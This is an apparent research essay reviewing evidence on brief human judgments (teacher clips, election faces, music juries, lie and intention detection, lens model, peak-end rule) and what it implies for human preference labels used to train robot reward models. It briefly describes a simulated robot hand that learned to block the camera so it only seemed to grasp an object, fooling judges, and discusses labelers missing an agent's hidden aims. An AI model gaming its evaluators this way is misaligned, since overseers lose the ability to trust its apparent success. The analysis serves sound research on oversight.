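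Deslauriers and colleagues think the extra effort is part of the reason, because students new to a subject take struggling as a sign that they aren't learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* provides survey evidence consistent with this. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little group activity. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning, though the difference in subject could also explain the result.

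A good first impression does not always outweigh the quality of the teaching that follows. *No Second Chance to Make a First Impression* points out that when early impressions of a teacher predict later evaluations, the impressions may be influencing the students' experience or reflecting real quality. Scripted lessons can separate these explanations. The University of Michigan's *Good first impression of teachers matter less than lesson quality* describes an experiment in which participants first saw an introduction that made a good or bad impression, then a good or bad lecture by the same instructor. In the bad lecture, the professor stumbled over information and lost track of the slides. Lecture quality strongly affected both learning and evaluations.

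This seems inconsistent with Carpenter's results, since her halting instructor did little harm to learning. Perhaps losing one's place damages the explanation itself, while reading a complete explanation haltingly doesn't. If so, viewers' approval tracks learning when the faults they notice are ones that reduce learning, but not when delivery varies independently of content.

Only the students who saw the one-minute video were thin-slice judges in the strict sense. The others sat through whole lessons and were judging their own learning, which they presumably had some inside information about. A stranger watching a ten-second silent clip has much less information.

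### Outside observers and measured results

A few researchers have tested whether outside observers can identify teachers with high value-added scores. These scores estimate how much a teacher's students gained on standardized tests compared with what one would expect of similar students. In a 2011 study by Michael Strong, John Gargani and Özge Hacıfazlıoğlu, judges from a variety of backgrounds tried to tell teachers with high scores from teachers with low ones. Gargani and Strong (2014), in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper*, report that the judges did no better than chance in any of the experiments, whether they used intuition or an established observation checklist. The judges still tended to agree with each other about which teachers were effective.

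This is the most worrying result for anyone who uses agreement as a check on labels. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that the judges share, and the panel's average will look more reliable as the panel grows. But the evidence is limited, because one of the experiments used clips of only seven teachers, and value-added scores are noisy estimates.

Gargani and Strong then designed a rubric to keep raters' irrelevant preferences out of their scores. The latest version has six items, including whether the teacher presents concepts clearly and how well the students seem to understand. In the first of seven validation studies, two undergraduates with no teaching experience used an earlier version to rate complete lessons by six of the same teachers. They sorted all six correctly into four high and two low. There are 15 ways to split six teachers like this, so guessing would succeed one time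 in 15. Across the later studies, raters who had four hours of training and watched 20 minutes of one lesson did as well as or better than raters using instruments with ten times as many items.

Gargani and Strong developed the rubric themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. They also changed two things at once: the new raters saw much more of each lesson and had better instructions. Still, the improvement suggests that some of the failure in 2011 came from judges attending to the wrong things rather than from a complete lack of evidence in the lessons.

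Even trained observers who use established instruments and watch whole lessons have difficulty predicting how much students learn. Gargani and Strong list earlier studies in which the correlation between observers' scores and student achievement was between −.03 and .05 for one instrument and between .30 and .56 for another. *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction* notes that observation scores and value-added scores often identify different teachers as effective.

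The results for surgery are more encouraging. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. These videos were much longer than thin slices, and the judges were experts. The videos also showed the work itself, whereas a video of a teacher mostly leaves out what matters, which is what the students are learning.

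### Faces and elections

Voters' opinions decide elections, so researchers can test whether strangers predict the result without judging whether voters chose correctly. Strangers can do this from surprisingly little information. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed people photographs of the two main candidates in American congressional races and asked which looked more competent. They excluded answers from people who recognized a candidate. The candidate who looked more competent to most people had won about 72% of the Senate races and 67% of the House races.

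People form impressions of competence from faces almost immediately. In *First Impressions* (2006), Willis and Todorov showed faces for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second and asked for judgments of traits such as competence and trustworthiness. Judgments after a tenth of a second correlated well with those of other people who had as long as they liked. Extra time made people more confident but did not significantly increase the agreement. The experiment tested whether people agreed about the same photographs, not whether the people who looked competent were competent, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that quick impressions are accurate.

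In *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections* (Benjamin and Shapiro, 2009), participants watched ten-second silent video clips of debates between unfamiliar candidates for governor and guessed who won the election. Their guesses accounted for more than 20% of the variation in vote share across 58 elections, more than economic conditions did. Turning on the sound gave participants information about policy but, if anything, made their predictions worse.

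Some of the correlation between looking competent and winning elections may arise before anybody votes. In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009) found that parties tend to run challengers with more competent-looking faces in more competitive races. After accounting for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face shifted independents' votes by about four percentage points and had not decided any of the 99 races they studied. A brief judgment can therefore predict an outcome well without revealing much about its cause. Whether the correlation comes from voters' choices or parties' choices, it does not establish that the winner governs better.

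### Music competitions

Music competitions fall between elections and exams, because the outcome is a jury's opinion, but the jurors are experts who are supposed to judge the playing. In Chia-Jung Tsay's *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), participants saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten classical competitions and tried to pick the winner. Guessing would be right a third of the time. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) describes one of the experiments, in which people with little musical experience were right 52.5% of the time with silent video and 25.5% with sound alone. Professional musicians showed the same pattern. Even when Tsay reduced the video to moving outlines, participants were right 48.8% of the time.

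Tsay's data can't separate two explanations for the silent viewers' success, because nobody had a measure of musical quality apart from the verdict. The more obvious explanation is that the juries were swayed by what they saw, so the silent viewers were predicting how the juries would respond to showmanship. But musicians who move expressively may also play expressively, in which case the viewers were picking up a real sign of quality.

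*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) repeated the experiment with nine of the ten original sets of clips and found the effect again, though it was smaller. When the study used different clips that paired each winner with a runner-up, people watching silent video performed at chance. When it paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, to make the difference in quality clearer, people who could hear the music did best.

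| Experiment | Performers to choose from | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, third experiment | Three finalists | 33.3% | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, first | Three finalists, mostly Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, second | Winner and runner-up, new clips | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
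| Mehr and colleagues, third | Winner and a player eliminated earlier | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues | Three violin semifinalists | 33.3% | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% |

Several of the sound-only figures are significantly below chance, which is odd because listeners who couldn't hear any difference would score at chance. To score below it, listeners must have systematically preferred losers, which a few unrepresentative clips could cause. Mehr and colleagues also point out that the original silent clips differed in camera angle, clothing and how much of the player was visible. Any of these might have given the winner away or made the winner look more impressive.

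Vogt and colleagues dealt with much of this by using only clips in which all three violinists played the same passage and were filmed in nearly the same way. Their 104 participants still picked the winner half the time with the sound off, and did not beat chance with the sound on. But the experiment included only four competitions, so one or two visually striking winners could account for much of the result, no matter how many participants took part.

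Results for groups of musicians are weaker. In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, a 2022 attempt to replicate Tsay's later work on ensembles, silent viewers were right 35.0% of the time, no better than chance. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) used recordings of Japanese brass band competitions and found no overall difference between sight and sound, though musicians from outside brass bands did better with silent video.

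These experiments suggest that appearance helps most in predicting a verdict when the players are nearly equal in quality. A 2023 experiment by Chiba and colleagues, which Vogt and colleagues review, tested this with piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese string instrument. The advantage of sight over sound depended on the gap in quality for both instruments, although only two of the four predictions held up. In Mehr's third experiment, where the gap was wide, silent video did not help at all. If appearance were a dependable sign of musical quality, a wide gap in quality should have been easier to see, but that experiment had only five pairs.

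### The prediction for labels on short segments

A labeler comparing two clips of a robot is in much the same position as these judges. The label records which clip the labeler approved of. If the findings carry over from people to machines, labels on short segments should predict other viewers' approval better than the robot's success, wherever the two can differ.

On some tasks, how good the behavior looks and how well it succeeds can hardly differ. If the goal is to close a drawer and the clip shows the drawer closing, a labeler who prefers success can see it directly, much like the surgeons watching an operation. This may be why Bakshi and Bose agreed with the true ranking on about 97% of their robot-arm pairs. For a running robot, success may mean covering more ground over a whole episode, and a smooth stride in a 1.5-second clip is only indirect evidence of that. The movements in *Residual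 Reward Models* that looked clumsy but scored high are a small example of appearance and success differing.

Style should influence labelers most when two segments are close in quality. Early in training, when one robot falls over and the other doesn't, nearly everyone will choose correctly. Later, the policy produces many segments of similar quality, so style matters more. The method that Christiano and colleagues used may increase this influence by showing labelers the pairs on which copies of the reward model disagree most. Those pairs probably include many that are hard to judge, although they may also include easy ones showing behavior new to the model. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval face a similar problem.

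A simulator would allow a direct test of the prediction, but nobody seems to have run one. One group of labelers would compare short segments. A second group would watch the full episodes and say which they preferred, without seeing any scores, and the simulator would supply each episode's true score. The prediction is that the first group's choices will agree with the second group's preferences more often than with the scores, and that the difference will be largest for close pairs and for tasks where the clip doesn't show the result. If the choices agreed with the scores just as often as with the preferences, the comparison with the teacher study would be misleading.

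## Judging intent and honesty from brief exposure

"Intent" can mean the immediate goal of a movement, such as picking up a bottle to pour from it, or a hidden aim, such as getting someone to believe a lie. People can often see the goal of a movement within a second or so, though they miss it more often than one might expect. They are barely better than chance at spotting a lie, even after most of a minute. Labelers may make both kinds of judgment, since it is hard to tell whether an agent is doing well without some idea of what it is trying to do.

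### The goal of a reach

People move differently depending on what they plan to do next. *The visible face of intention* describes an early experiment in which people picked up a disk either to throw it or to fit it carefully into place. Their hands spent longer slowing down when they were going to fit it. *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) tested whether viewers can use such differences.

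Researchers filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass, and tracked markers on each person's hand. They cut every video when the fingers touched the bottle, so viewers saw about one second of movement and had to guess whether the person would drink or pour. A statistical classifier using 16 measurements, such as wrist height and the gap between finger and thumb, sorted 92% of the movements correctly.

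Viewers did far worse. Cavallo and colleagues first showed one group the 100 most typical movements and scored their answers with a measure that corrects for bias toward one answer. The score was .61, meaning that a random drinking movement drew a more confident "drink" response than a random pouring movement 61% of the time. A second group saw all 256 movements from which those 100 came and was right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

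The researchers also modeled which features viewers relied on. Viewers tended to expect pouring when the wrist was low and drinking when it was high. The researchers then used the model to select 100 new movements that viewers should find easy, and a third group got 68% of these right. So people can use the cues when the cues are clear, but 68% is a poor estimate of accuracy on reaches in general, because the researchers selected for easy clips.

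The gap between the classifier and the viewers suggests that the movements contained information the viewers missed. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the classifier used three-dimensional measurements and learned from examples with known answers, while the viewers saw ordinary video from one side and got no feedback. Labelers are in the same position as the viewers.

Other results are mixed. Cavallo and colleagues cite one study in which viewers could tell from a grasp whether someone meant to cooperate or compete, and another in which viewers could not tell whether someone would eat an object or put it down. Most of this research uses close-ups of an arm and an object. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, viewers of more natural scenes could not tell the intentions apart.

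All these experiments tested a hard version of the task. Viewers could presumably see that the hand was reaching for the bottle, but they had trouble telling what it would do next. In everyday life, the surroundings often make the next step clear. *Investigating the ability to read others’ intentions using humanoid robots* points out that if someone reaches for a drawer when there is a closed bottle of wine on the table, we guess that they want a bottle opener and not a fork. A labeler watching a robot arm could make the same kind of guess from the objects in view. The arm's movement may be less helpful than a person's, since a trained policy doesn't necessarily slow down before a careful placement as a human hand does.

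### Shots and feints

Athletes have years of practice with immediate feedback, which Cavallo's viewers lacked. In 2008, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues showed people the beginnings of basketball free throws and asked whether each shot would go in. According to *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action*, players answered earlier and more accurately than novices, coaches and journalists. The players' advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they seem to have been reading the shooter's body. Coaches and journalists also watch a lot of basketball, which suggests that the players' advantage came at least partly from playing.

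Part of the players' advantage may come from optimism. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* reports that in several studies experts did better only on shots that went in. In one of them, experts predicted their own misses less accurately than novices did. Someone who usually predicts success will look skilled on shots that go in.

Feints are harder to judge because they are meant to mislead. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which rugby players watched video of an approaching opponent and predicted which way he would run. Skilled players did equally well whether or not the opponent used a deceptive side-step. Less skilled players did as well as skilled players when there was no deception, but significantly worse when there was.

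For *Detecting Deception in Movement* (2012), Brault, Bideau and colleagues recorded real attackers running at real defenders and kept side-steps that had sent the defender at least five centimeters the wrong way. They showed the runs in a virtual-reality headset to 14 professional players and 14 students who had never played. Each run stopped either when the attacker's foot landed just before the first change of direction, or 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds later. The professionals were significantly more accurate at judging which way the runner would go. Their answers followed the runner's center of mass, while the students' answers followed the upper body and the outer foot. An attacker can mislead a defender with his shoulders and foot, but his center of mass has to move in the direction he actually runs. When participants could move to intercept the attacker, the professionals also waited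 longer before committing.

Expertise doesn't always protect against feints. In *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer*, step-overs caused many errors among both skilled and less skilled observers, though the skilled ones made fewer. In *How to Trick Your Opponent*, eight experienced goalkeepers saved fewer penalties when the kicker used a fake.

Even people with no training can easily spot some kinds of physical pretense. Raffan and colleagues describe an experiment by Runeson and Frykholm in which actors lifted boxes weighing between 6.5 and 19 kilograms, then lifted a 4-kilogram box while pretending it was as heavy as one of the others. Viewers who saw only points of light at the actors' joints were still very good at spotting the pretense. A heavy box forces the body to move in ways that are hard to imitate without the weight. Spoken lies have no such physical constraint,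 and people find them much harder to detect.

### How often people catch a lie

In most deception research, people lie or tell the truth on camera and strangers judge which they did. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, well within the usual limit for a thin slice. Judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

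With accuracy this low, suspicion is almost useless when lies are rare. If one message in a hundred is a lie, and judges catch 48% of lies but also call 39% of truths lies, only about 1.2% of the messages they call lies actually are.

Accuracy was much the same from study to study. No sample of judges averaged more than 73%, and the true variation between studies had a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video and 54.0% with both picture and sound. Within individual studies, they did better even with written transcripts than with silent video. This suggests that people may struggle to spot a hidden aim in a silent clip of a robot.

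The 54% accuracy figure and the correlation of .31 that the 1992 meta-analysis found for detecting deception are on different scales. If lies and truths were equally common, and judges gave each answer equally often, a correlation of .31 between single verdicts and the truth would mean about 65% correct, while 54% correct would mean a correlation of only .08. But Ambady and Rosenthal correlated the criterion with a panel's average rating rather than with single verdicts, and most of the studies they analyzed had not reported how often judges were right.

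Averaging can turn a slight ability into a respectable correlation, as Bond and DePaulo's own figures show. They also expressed accuracy as d, the gap between how often judges believed truths and how often they believed lies, divided by a standard deviation that usually measured how much judges differed. Judges believed 61.3% of truths and 52.4% of lies. In a typical study each judge saw 16 messages, so say eight of each. If the answers were independent, a judge's percentage over eight messages would have a standard deviation of about 17.4 points from chance alone. Therefore

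$$d \approx \frac{61.3-52.4}{17.4} \approx 0.51, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}} \approx .25$$

Bond and DePaulo actually found slightly lower values, .39 for d and .21 for r. Their r is below the .31 from 1992, perhaps because panels average over judges as well, or because the earlier figure rests on only 16 results. A reward model also pools many judgments, so it could pick up a faint sign of a hidden aim that no single labeler uses reliably, but only if the clips contain such a sign.

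### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges could fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. Surveys seem to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which isn't a valid sign of lying. If judges were relying on such beliefs, teaching them more accurate ones should help a lot.

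*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined which behaviors judges respond to. It combined correlations between speakers' behaviors and judges' belief that they were lying, then compared them with correlations between the same behaviors and real lying. A positive number in the table means that more of the behavior is associated with lying, or with being judged to be lying.

| Speaker's behavior or impression | Correlation with seeming to lie | Correlation with lying |
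|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Gives a plausible account | −.47 | −.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Seems cooperative | −.41 | −.32 |
| Gives details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

Eye contact had only a small effect on judgments of lying, although people say in surveys that it matters. Across 57 cues, those that influenced judges more also tended to be better signs of lying (r = .59). The main difference was that the cues were more strongly related to seeming to lie than to actually lying, with an average correlation of about .25 for the first and .09 for the second.

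To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used a formula that splits it into three parts:

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = R_{\text{lying}} \times R_{\text{judgment}} \times G, \qquad .21 = .36 \times .63 \times .93$$

Here $R_{\text{lying}}$ is how well a speaker's behavior predicts lying, and $R_{\text{judgment}}$ is how well the same behavior predicts the judges' verdicts. $G$ is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, so it shows whether judges weigh the cues in roughly the right way. $G$ is .93, so judges could gain little by weighing the cues differently. Even judges who weighed these cues perfectly and consistently would reach an accuracy of only .36. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the cues are weak.

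The formula is a weaker test than it looks because no study had measured $G$ directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing .21 by the other two numbers, which guarantees that the equation balances. They also assumed that what the cues fail to predict about lying is unrelated to what they fail to predict about judgments. When they instead used estimates of that relationship from other fields, they put $G$ between .73 and .86. That is still high, so the conclusion probably holds, but judges could be making more errors than the first calculation implied.

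Competence is a troubling exception, because judges were much more likely to suspect people who seemed incompetent, even though seeming competent had almost no relation to lying. The second finding comes from only three studies with 90 speakers. If labelers treat a skillful manner as a sign of good faith, they will trust a polished agent more than a clumsy one. None of the experiments here tested this with machines.

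### Context and evidence

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks the search for cues is misguided. In his truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also objects to treating cues as separate signals, which he says models like Hartwig and Bond's do. Hesitation, fidgeting and a lack of detail tend to occur together and create an overall impression, or demeanor. Some people's demeanor doesn't match their honesty. An honest autistic person may seem deceptive, and a confident, friendly extrovert may seem honest while lying. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, investigate beforehand, and check whether what the person says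 fits the known facts.

Some evidence suggests that this works better. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) quotes Levine as saying that useful context raised accuracy to as much as 75% in several experiments. It also describes a 2001 study in which students reached 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus. In 2002, Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had uncovered, and most described finding evidence or hearing a confession. That last result is weaker support than it seems, because people can be sure they uncovered a lie only if something confirmed it. A study of uncovered lies will therefore include many cases with evidence or confessions.

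Many researchers have looked for conditions in which demeanor gives liars away. Paul Ekman and others object that laboratory lies are often trivial, and that a liar with a lot to lose should show more strain. Bond and DePaulo found some support for this in experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed. Motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from truths. Comparisons across studies didn't show this difference, but they did show that motivated speakers look less honest whether or not they are lying. On silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones.

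Experience doesn't help much either. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than nonexperts who saw the same messages. Training produces only a modest gain, according to Street. Researchers occasionally report accuracy of around 70%, but Bond and DePaulo note that those tests used few messages and that the high scores came from only some of the judges or some of the tests. With hundreds of samples, a few should score that high by luck.

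People may detect lies poorly in part because they are asked directly whether someone is lying. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that calling someone a liar can have bad consequences, especially if the accusation is wrong. They argue that indirect measures may reveal some ability to detect lies that explicit verdicts miss. Comparing two clips is an indirect measure, since nobody asks the labeler whether the agent is being deceptive. A labeler might mark down a clip that felt wrong without knowing why. But even an unconscious judgment needs evidence, and Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that behavior usually provides little.

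### Seeing purpose in shapes and machines

Viewers see intentions even in things that have none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment with a short animated film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one or two described living beings that chased, fought or hid from one another, although the film showed only moving shapes, without faces or bodies.

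People show this tendency with robots too, but less strongly. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people photographs of a humanoid robot in everyday scenes and asked how well mechanical and mental explanations fitted what it did. People somewhat favored the mechanical explanations but accepted a fair number of the mental ones. The balance might be different with video, which shows movement.

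A labeler who watches a clip of an agent will therefore probably see it as trying to do something, whether or not the trained network contains anything like a goal. This is often harmless and even useful. If a robot arm moves toward a cup, "it's reaching for the cup" is a good summary of the clip.

A labeler can misjudge intent when a clip fits several explanations. Suppose the cup was always on the left side of the table during training. The arm may have learned to move toward cups, or to move left. In a 1.5-second clip with the cup on the left, the two policies would look identical even to someone skilled at reading movement, and a labeler would probably describe both as reaching for the cup. Moving the cup to the right would show which policy the arm had learned, much as checking a fact can expose a lie that the speaker's manner did not.

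An agent can also mislead a viewer without intending to deceive. Raffan and colleagues count a movement as deceptive only if the person making it intends to mislead, so a penalty taker who slips and sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has made an honest mistake. The simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object. By that definition it was probably not deceptive, but it still fooled the people judging it, and looking for signs of dishonesty would not have helped them.

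If these findings carry over to agents, labelers should usually agree about what an agent appears to be reaching for, and be right. They should be less accurate about what it will do next, and close to chance about why it is acting when the clip fits more than one reason. The earlier result on robot videos is consistent with this, since viewers without a disclosure were about as poor at judging whether a robot was behaving authentically as people are at detecting lies.

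## The features that brief judgments rely on

The formula that Hartwig and Bond used for lie detection comes from the lens model, a general account of how people judge things they can't observe directly. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception, developed the model from an idea of Fritz Heider's.

### The lens model

A weather forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature (the criterion) from visible features, or cues, such as today's temperature and rainfall. Each cue has a validity, how strongly it is related to the criterion, and a utilization, how strongly it influences the judgment. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median psychologist's estimates correlated .47 with the patients' scores on an IQ test.

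To find out what limits a judge's accuracy, researchers fit two linear models to the same cues $X_j$. One predicts the criterion, $Y_e$, and the other predicts the judge's answers, $Y_s$:

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The correlation between the judgments and the criterion is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

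Here $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the criterion, and $R_s$ is how consistently the judge follows the second model. $G$, the match, is the correlation between the two models' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between their errors. It is positive if, for example, the judge uses a good cue that the researcher left out.

The equation follows from splitting the criterion and the judgments each into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. If both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the remainders have $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. Multiplying the standard deviations of the two predicted parts by the correlation between those parts gives one term, and the same calculation for the remainders gives the other. There are no other terms because the remainders of a regression don't correlate with its cues.

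Suppose $C$ is zero, the cues predict the criterion at .6, and the judge is consistent at .8. If the match is .7, accuracy is .6 × .8 × .7, or .34, and by the arcsine formula the judge orders 61% of random pairs correctly. If the match is .2, accuracy falls to .10 and the judge orders 53% correctly. A judge who used these cues perfectly would reach an accuracy of only .6 and order 70% of pairs correctly.

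People often do better than this. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks and found averages of .55 for accuracy, .81 for match, .80 for consistency and .79 for the predictability of the criterion. But many of those tasks had only two or three cues, and the average match fell from .88 to .71 when there were more than three. A video of a moving robot contains far more than three. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports an average accuracy of .42 across 43 tasks and .22 for studies in psychology.

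Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how accurate judgments would be if a linear model of each judge replaced the judge. The model uses the judge's cues and weights but applies them with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is about $G R_e$. This averaged .64, compared with .55 for the judges. A reward model is a more complicated model of its labelers and should remove some of their inconsistency in the same way. In the example, perfect consistency would raise accuracy from .34 to .42 for the judge with the good match, but only from .10 to .12 for the judge with the poor one.

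The results of a lens study depend on which cues the researcher measures. Murphy and Hall note that exploratory studies sometimes find accurate judgments but no cue that explains them, presumably because the judges used a cue that the researchers did not measure.

### Confidence, optimism and energy

The teacher study is the best-known evidence on which impressions predict approval. The table shows how judges' ratings of silent clips of various lengths correlated with evaluations of the teachers. Students evaluated the college teachers, and the principal evaluated the high school teachers.

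| Judges' rating | College, 10 s | College, 5 s | College, 2 s | High school, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | .84 | .35 | .64 | .58 |
| Confident | .82 | .58 | .62 | .35 |
| Active | .77 | .55 | .69 | .41 |
| Enthusiastic | .76 | .45 | .61 | .62 |
| Warm | .67 | .50 | .54 | .63 |
| Supportive | .55 | .36 | .66 | .74 |
| Honest | .32 | .28 | .63 | .42 |

The first column suggests that confidence, optimism and energy predict a teacher's evaluations and that apparent honesty hardly does. The judges' lower agreement about honesty explains little of the gap. Correcting for disagreement among judges, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability, raises the correlation to only .41 for honesty, compared with .88 for confidence.

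The other columns make the ranking look much less secure. When judges saw two-second clips of the same college teachers, the correlations were .63 for honesty and .62 for confidence. In the high school sample, supportiveness was the best predictor, and the correlation for confidence fell to .35. With 13 teachers in each sample, even the drop from .82 to .35 is not statistically significant. The samples are too small to establish that confidence is a better cue than warmth.

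Ambady and Rosenthal also had assistants count specific behaviors, which shows how each behavior correlated with the judges' impressions and with the ratings from students or principals. Among college teachers, fidgeting with the hands correlated −.70 with student evaluations but only −.39 with the judges' overall impression. Frowning correlated more strongly with the impression (−.61) than with the evaluations (−.46). Among high school teachers, smiling correlated .71 with the impression and .33 with the principal's rating. The judges may therefore have given too little weight to fidgeting and too much to facial expressions, although these correlations are as imprecise as the others.

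These findings all concern approval. Student ratings are only weakly related to learning, so a confident manner could still be a poor cue to how much students learn.

### Attractiveness and the halo effect

The 15 ratings in the college sample had an average correlation of .67 with one another, and a single underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variance. Judges mostly saw some teachers as better than others in every way.

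The halo effect, in which a favorable impression of one quality raises ratings of others, would produce this pattern. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly separate qualities were too closely correlated. But correlated ratings can't prove a halo effect, because warm teachers may really be more enthusiastic. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson removed that ambiguity in 1977 by filming one instructor acting warm in one interview and cold in another, with the same foreign accent in both. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing than students who saw the cold one did.

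Physical attractiveness is the standard example of a feature that creates a halo effect. Ambady and Rosenthal cite a 1991 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and colleagues, in which attractiveness strongly affected judgments of social competence, somewhat affected judgments of intellectual competence, and had no effect on judgments of integrity or concern for others. Among the teachers, attractiveness correlated .32 with student evaluations and −.18 with the principal's ratings, but neither correlation was significant. Movement and voice may weaken the effect of attractiveness, since studies that use photographs generally find stronger effects than studies that use video.

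Attractiveness should matter little when a labeler compares two clips of the same simulated robot, because the body is identical in both. But the halo effect could still carry over from one aspect of the robot's behavior to another. A labeler who thinks the robot looks skillful may also assume that it is being careful. If so, separate ratings of skill and safety would mostly measure the same overall impression.

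### Smooth movement and fluent speech

Fluency strongly affects how much people approve of a lecturer, as Carpenter's experiments showed, but it is a poor cue to how much students learn. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with a robot arm. The arm carried a cup along the same path every time, but the researchers varied its speed and whether it paused. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. Many called it smooth, natural or jerky, and many others chose words such as cautious, deliberate or hesitant.

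Another 40 people watched four versions, fast and slow, with and without a pause, and rated the robot on seven-point scales. The pause made the robot seem less competent, less confident and less natural. Moving faster made it seem more confident but barely changed how competent it seemed. Viewers seem to have treated the pause as a sign that the robot was unsure what to do. Efficiency doesn't easily explain the effect, since people who penalized the pause for wasting time should also have penalized slow movement.

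Whether a pause is such a sign depends on how the robot works. Zhou and colleagues point out that motion planners for robot arms mostly choose the path and leave the timing to a separate controller. A hesitant movement may then come from the controller, even if the path is good. Jerkiness could be more informative with a trained policy that chooses every small motion, since it may mean that the policy is switching between inconsistent actions.

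Some labelers notice smoothness without being asked about it. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can to a bin, then asked them to watch a recording of their session and recall their thinking. Six mentioned smoothness, but all 12 named safety or efficiency as their top priority. Smoothness may settle the choice only when two clips look equally safe and quick. Or people may misreport what influences them, as they seem to do when they say that liars avoid eye contact.

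### Peaks and endings

Someone judging a clip has to combine several moments into one verdict. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held it there for 60 seconds and then for 30 more as the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When choosing which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, which involved more pain overall but was less painful at the end.

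Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in patients having colonoscopies. Their later ratings of the procedure tracked the worst moment and the last few minutes (the peak-end rule) and had almost no relation to how long it lasted (duration neglect).

The peak-end rule would produce misleading labels for a reward model that adds up rewards over time. Suppose two clips each last 25 steps. In clip A, the robot earns 1 on each of the first 24 steps and 0.2 on the last, for a total of 24.2. In clip B, it earns 0.5 on each of the first 24 steps and 1 on the last, for a total of 13. The average of peak and end is 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so a labeler who followed the rule would choose B, even though its total reward is about half of A's.

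The ending is a better cue for some tasks than for others. The last frame may show everything that matters about closing a drawer, but it is no more informative than any other frame when a robot has to cover ground. The single worst moment can also deserve a lot of weight if it is a fall.

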